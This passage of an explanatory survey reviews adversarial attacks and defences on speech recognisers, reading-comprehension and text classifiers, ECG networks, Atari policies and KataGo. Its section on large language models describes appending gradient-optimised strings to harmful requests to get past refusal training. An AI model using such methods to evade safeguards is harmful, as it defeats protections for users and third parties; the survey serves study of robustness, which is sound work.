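Every attack in the table was computed on the undefended model, so the results show only that the defences stop examples made for a different model. Adversarial training seems to stop the silencing sound completely under these conditions, but Raina and colleagues had already found that such a sound rarely works on a second Whisper model. Retraining might therefore disable the old sound without making a new one any harder to find.

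The feature attack got through without any knowledge of the defences. It does not add noise to the recording. It converts the speech into features with a network called WavLM, alters the features, and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder:

altered recording = V(E(x) + δ).

Here E extracts the features, V is the vocoder, and δ is a perturbation of the features whose L2 norm is at most 10% of theirs. Adversarial training prepares a model only for the kinds of change it has trained on, which in this case were additions to the sound wave. Purification probably fails because it removes what doesn't resemble natural speech, and a vocoder's output does resemble it.

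Ten volunteers heard no difference between the original and altered clips in 86% of pairs, about the same share as when listeners in Qin's study heard the same recording twice. People who transcribed the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.5%. Whisper's word error rate was 78% when the altered speech was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones.

Attackers who know about a defence usually do better. Żelasko's vocoder no longer protected the transcripts once the attacker could compute gradients through it. Wong and Shen found that a low-pass filter with a cut-off between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz weakened the silencing sound most, but they had not trained the sound to survive filtering. The GhostPrefix sounds were trained with random cut-offs between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, which include that range. Nafez's group achieved the best result against informed attackers. Their private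 recognisers resisted even attackers who trained a surrogate in the same way, but only for small perturbations of the sound wave.

Liu and colleagues suggest two defences against sounds placed before the speech. Adding short clicks to the first second of a recording noticeably reduced GhostPrefix's success, although they give no figures. An attacker could also include clicks in training. The second defence is to compare the openings of many recordings, because an attacker who reuses one universal sound leaves the same trace each time. They did not test this, and it might raise false alarms because the sounds imitate ordinary notifications.

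## Text, heart recordings and games

An attacker can usually change a pixel or an audio sample by a tiny amount. The smallest change to a sentence is one character, and changing a single word can reverse the sentence's meaning. Tiny changes to a heart recording are possible, but doctors read the recording as a curve and notice jagged edges. In a board game, an attacker who follows the rules can't tamper with the input.

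### A distracting sentence

Text is discrete, like the bytes of a malware file. Instead of looking for small edits, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a whole sentence. They attacked systems that answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the correct answer is Prague. The attack has four steps:

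1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. Here "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Chicago".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules.
4. Pay online workers to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The result, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", goes at the end of the paragraph. The attacker tries up to five approved sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In a weaker version, the attacker adds one approved sentence at random, without querying the system. In a stronger one, the attacker searches for any ten words that mislead the system, whether or not they are grammatical. The table shows average F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

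| Text added to the paragraph | Four systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 92.6% |
| One approved sentence at random | 43.4% | 89.2% |
| Worst of up to five approved sentences | 31.3% | 79.5% |
| Ten words found by search | 6.7% | not tested |

Across the 16 systems that Jia and Liang tested, the approved sentences lowered the average score from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's score also fell, partly because the test counted the worst of several attempts and so picked up the occasional mistakes everyone makes. Only 27% of people's new errors came from the added sentence, compared with 97% of the systems' errors. The researchers read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that could pass for a real answer to the question.

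Jia and Liang call these reading systems "overstable". An image classifier that mistakes a bus for an ostrich reacts to a change that should make no difference. The reading systems made the opposite error and missed a change that mattered, treating a sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla because most of the words matched. Tramèr's group later found the same fault in the image classifier that kept its answer after a 3 became a 5.

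Retraining one system on such sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when the researchers put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

### Ranking swaps with a gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text. Their target sorts news stories into four topics and reads them one character at a time. It represents each character as a list with an entry for every symbol in the alphabet, which is 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the others. The gradient therefore has an entry for every symbol at every position, including symbols that aren't there. Replacing symbol a with symbol b changes the loss by approximately

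∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a).

A single gradient computation ranks all possible swaps. For a story of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing each swap separately would require running the model 13,800 times.

The same method works for models that represent each word as a vector. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector e(w) of the current word w, replacing w with w′ changes the loss by about (e(w′) − e(w)) · g. Suppose a model correctly rates "this was a good movie" as positive, the vector for "good" is (1, 0.5), and g is (2, −1).

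| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "good" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | (2, −0.5) | (1, −1) | +3 |
| decent | (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.1) | +0.7 |
| great | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.5 |

The top-ranked swap is useless to the attacker, because a model that changes its answer when "good" becomes "bad" is working correctly. The attacker therefore needs a separate rule to exclude swaps that change the meaning. The estimates are also rough, since a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and a swap is a large one. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore applied the best-ranked swaps, recomputed the gradient, and kept the ten most promising combinations at each stage.

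Changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). By changing up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of stories. The researchers allowed only changes that produced non-words, so that readers would see a typing error instead of a different word. People who sorted the stories by topic had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions. This test shows that the meaning survived, although the typing errors were plainly visible.

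Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary stories. The researchers trained on a faster, weaker attack than the one they tested with, which probably limited the benefit, as it had for image classifiers.

### Synonyms that are not synonyms

Fooling a model by swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar vector and the same part of speech, and found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the film reviews that their model had classified correctly. Some replaced "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review, which the model then rated as positive.

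Later attacks reported much higher success rates. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) replaces words with near-synonyms using a genetic algorithm. TextFooler, another widely used attack, replaces words one at a time until the model's answer changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found that both attacks' swaps often changed the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the rules for swaps to match people's judgements, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

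Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found similar problems in four common methods of choosing replacements. One cause is that dictionaries list synonyms for every sense of a word, and the methods ignore which sense the sentence uses. The early success rates are therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails on text that keeps its original meaning.

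Valid examples do exist, though. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked people to swap words in reviews while watching the model's response. Participants found many swaps that fooled the model and kept the meaning. Their examples read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but participants needed far fewer attempts to find them.

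### Large language models

In 2023, researchers used gradient-ranked swaps to attack chat models. They added a string of apparently meaningless text to a request the model would normally refuse, then kept changing the string to make the model more likely to comply. Some strings that worked on open models also worked on commercial ones. The aim had changed from earlier attacks. The request itself was plainly harmful, and the attacker wanted to get past the model's training to refuse, so the added text could be as strange as necessary.

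*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the field now studies problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than before. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but people disagree about which of a chatbot's answers are harmful. Companies also update their models as new attacks appear, so researchers often can't repeat an experiment.

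Attacks on language models are also less reliable. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box attacks could generally break undefended image classifiers of any size, but gradients are less effective when the attacker must choose among discrete words. A language model may therefore withstand an automatic attack only because the attack was weak. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes accounting for how much computation an attacker uses, which would at least put weak and strong attacks on the same scale.

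Larger models do not reliably resist attacks better. Whisper's larger versions resisted attacks on speech better than its smaller ones, but the 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* reports weak and inconsistent trends with size for language models. Attackers can also use sound, which allows small changes that text does not, as in the 2026 attacks on audio language models.

### Heart recordings that must look smooth

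An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a changing voltage. Smartwatches can now record simple ECGs, and doctors could not read them all, so companies use neural networks to read them. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked one of the winning networks from a 2017 competition. The network sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. Its accuracy on unaltered recordings was 88%.

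Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the network but left square steps in the curve. It moves each value by the sign of its gradient, so neighbouring values can end up at opposite limits, and a heart doesn't produce such jumps. Smoothing the finished perturbation might remove the very parts that fooled the network. Han and colleagues instead included the smoothing in the optimisation:

altered recording = x + (1/5) · (θ ⊛ K₁ + … + θ ⊛ K₅).

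Here θ is a raw perturbation, and ⊛ K replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The five sets of weights are bell-shaped and between 5 and 19 values wide. The attack adjusts θ, but only the smoothed result reaches the network. A plain average of three values, for example, would turn the middle of (10, −10, 10) into 3.3 but leave the middle of (10, 10, 10) at 10. The search therefore tends to find changes that rise and fall gradually.

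The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. It always aimed to have atrial fibrillation classified as "normal", the most dangerous mistake for a patient. Two doctors, one a specialist in heart rhythms, then examined the recordings.

| Test | Result, averaged over the two doctors |
|---|---|
| Original and smooth altered version belong to the same class | 98.6% of 250 pairs |
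| Told the altered version from the original, ordinary attack | 95% of 100 pairs |
| Told the altered version from the original, smooth attack | 62% of 100 pairs |

Guessing would give 50% in the last two rows, so the doctors could still see something odd in about a quarter of the smooth examples. The 2019 version of the paper says that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the altered recordings, but that figure is the doctors' result from the first row.

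Han and colleagues then added random noise to their perturbations and smoothed them again. The resulting examples still fooled the network for 87.6% of the recordings on which the attack had worked. This suggests that the errors cover a region around each example, but the test is milder than it sounds because smoothing removes much of the added noise.

In *ECGadv* (2019), another attack on ECGs, most people found perturbations limited by a measure of smoothness harder to see than those limited by the L2 norm. Smoothness therefore seems to match human judgement better than a norm does here, much as masking thresholds do for sound. Cardiologists gave all the altered recordings the same label as the originals.

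Both attacks changed stored data. Medical Xpress, in *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), reported that an attacker would need direct access to the recording, which is unlikely with someone else's device. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) criticises earlier work as limited to software simulations, and presents perturbations designed for the constraints of a physical attack. But Han and colleagues were also worried about false insurance claims and biased clinical trials, where the person who gains from the change may already have the data.

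They suggest that doctors are harder to fool because they rely on coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats, which a small perturbation barely affects. Networks that relied more on such features might be more robust.

### Changing what an Atari player sees

A game-playing network has a policy, which chooses an action for each situation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked networks that play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each network's input is the last four screen images, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels each. These inputs have no correct label, so the researchers treated the network's preferred action as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely.

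In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. A change this small is lost when the image is stored with 8 bits per pixel. It is therefore invisible, but an attacker could not deliver it through an ordinary screen image and would have to change the pixel values just before they reach the network.

An attack with an L1 limit did the most damage. At the same setting, this limit allows about 28 of the 28,224 pixels to change from black to white. In Pong, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball. A person would also see the fake ball, but could probably tell which ball was moving normally.

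Huang and colleagues trained networks with three algorithms, and all the networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples. The examples also transferred between networks, but did less damage when the attacker's network was trained with a different algorithm from the target's. All these attacks assume that someone can tamper with the network's input.

### Beating KataGo without touching the input

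In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search possible continuations. The number of positions it examines is called its visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo using only legal moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters or gradients. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

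The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so the group trained another adversary against the repaired version. The new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

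| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary exploits one weakness in KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

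People can exploit the weakness too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to the Korean newspapers *Electronic Times* (2026) and *Segye Ilbo* (2026).

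### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more repairs. In the first repair, KataGo and the adversary took turns training to beat each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each.

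| Repair | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
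| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then has to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. More search helps KataGo avoid the mistake.

The repairs made attacks take more computation and often succeed less, but none made KataGo safe. The two repairs that trained KataGo on ring attacks worked well against the attacks used in training. The new ring attacks varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person but was apparently enough to fool the network. Rings rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so it sees few examples of the many possible kinds. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training against an identical opponent discourages the exploration that would reveal the problem.

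In August 2026, KataGo began switching its training games to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient, according to KataGo's website. The 2024 result gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness.

### Is a losing position an adversarial example?

The attack on KataGo is not an adversarial example under the definition used for images and sound, because there is no original input x or perturbation δ, and KataGo receives the true board position. Wang and colleagues describe a closer equivalent, in which Lan and colleagues added two stones to a position and made KataGo play badly when it searched very little. But an attacker who can place stones at will has easier ways to win.

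Goodfellow's broader definition of 2018 covers the ring attack, because the adversary designs the position to cause a mistake. The position also meets the broadest condition that Tramèr's group set out, that the model's answer differs from the one people would give. KataGo's network predicts a win, while a person who knows the trick can see that the ring is in danger. Calling the position an adversarial example is therefore reasonable if the term means any deliberately constructed input that a model gets wrong, but that definition leaves out the comparison with an original input that made the 2013 findings surprising.

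The choice affects how researchers measure robustness. When an attack involves no perturbation, they have no perturbation norm to limit, so Tseng and colleagues ask how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary and whether extra search lets the program overcome its weaknesses. They also ask whether an attacker can make the program lose through a mistake that a human would not make. KataGo fails this last test, since even a novice can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack.
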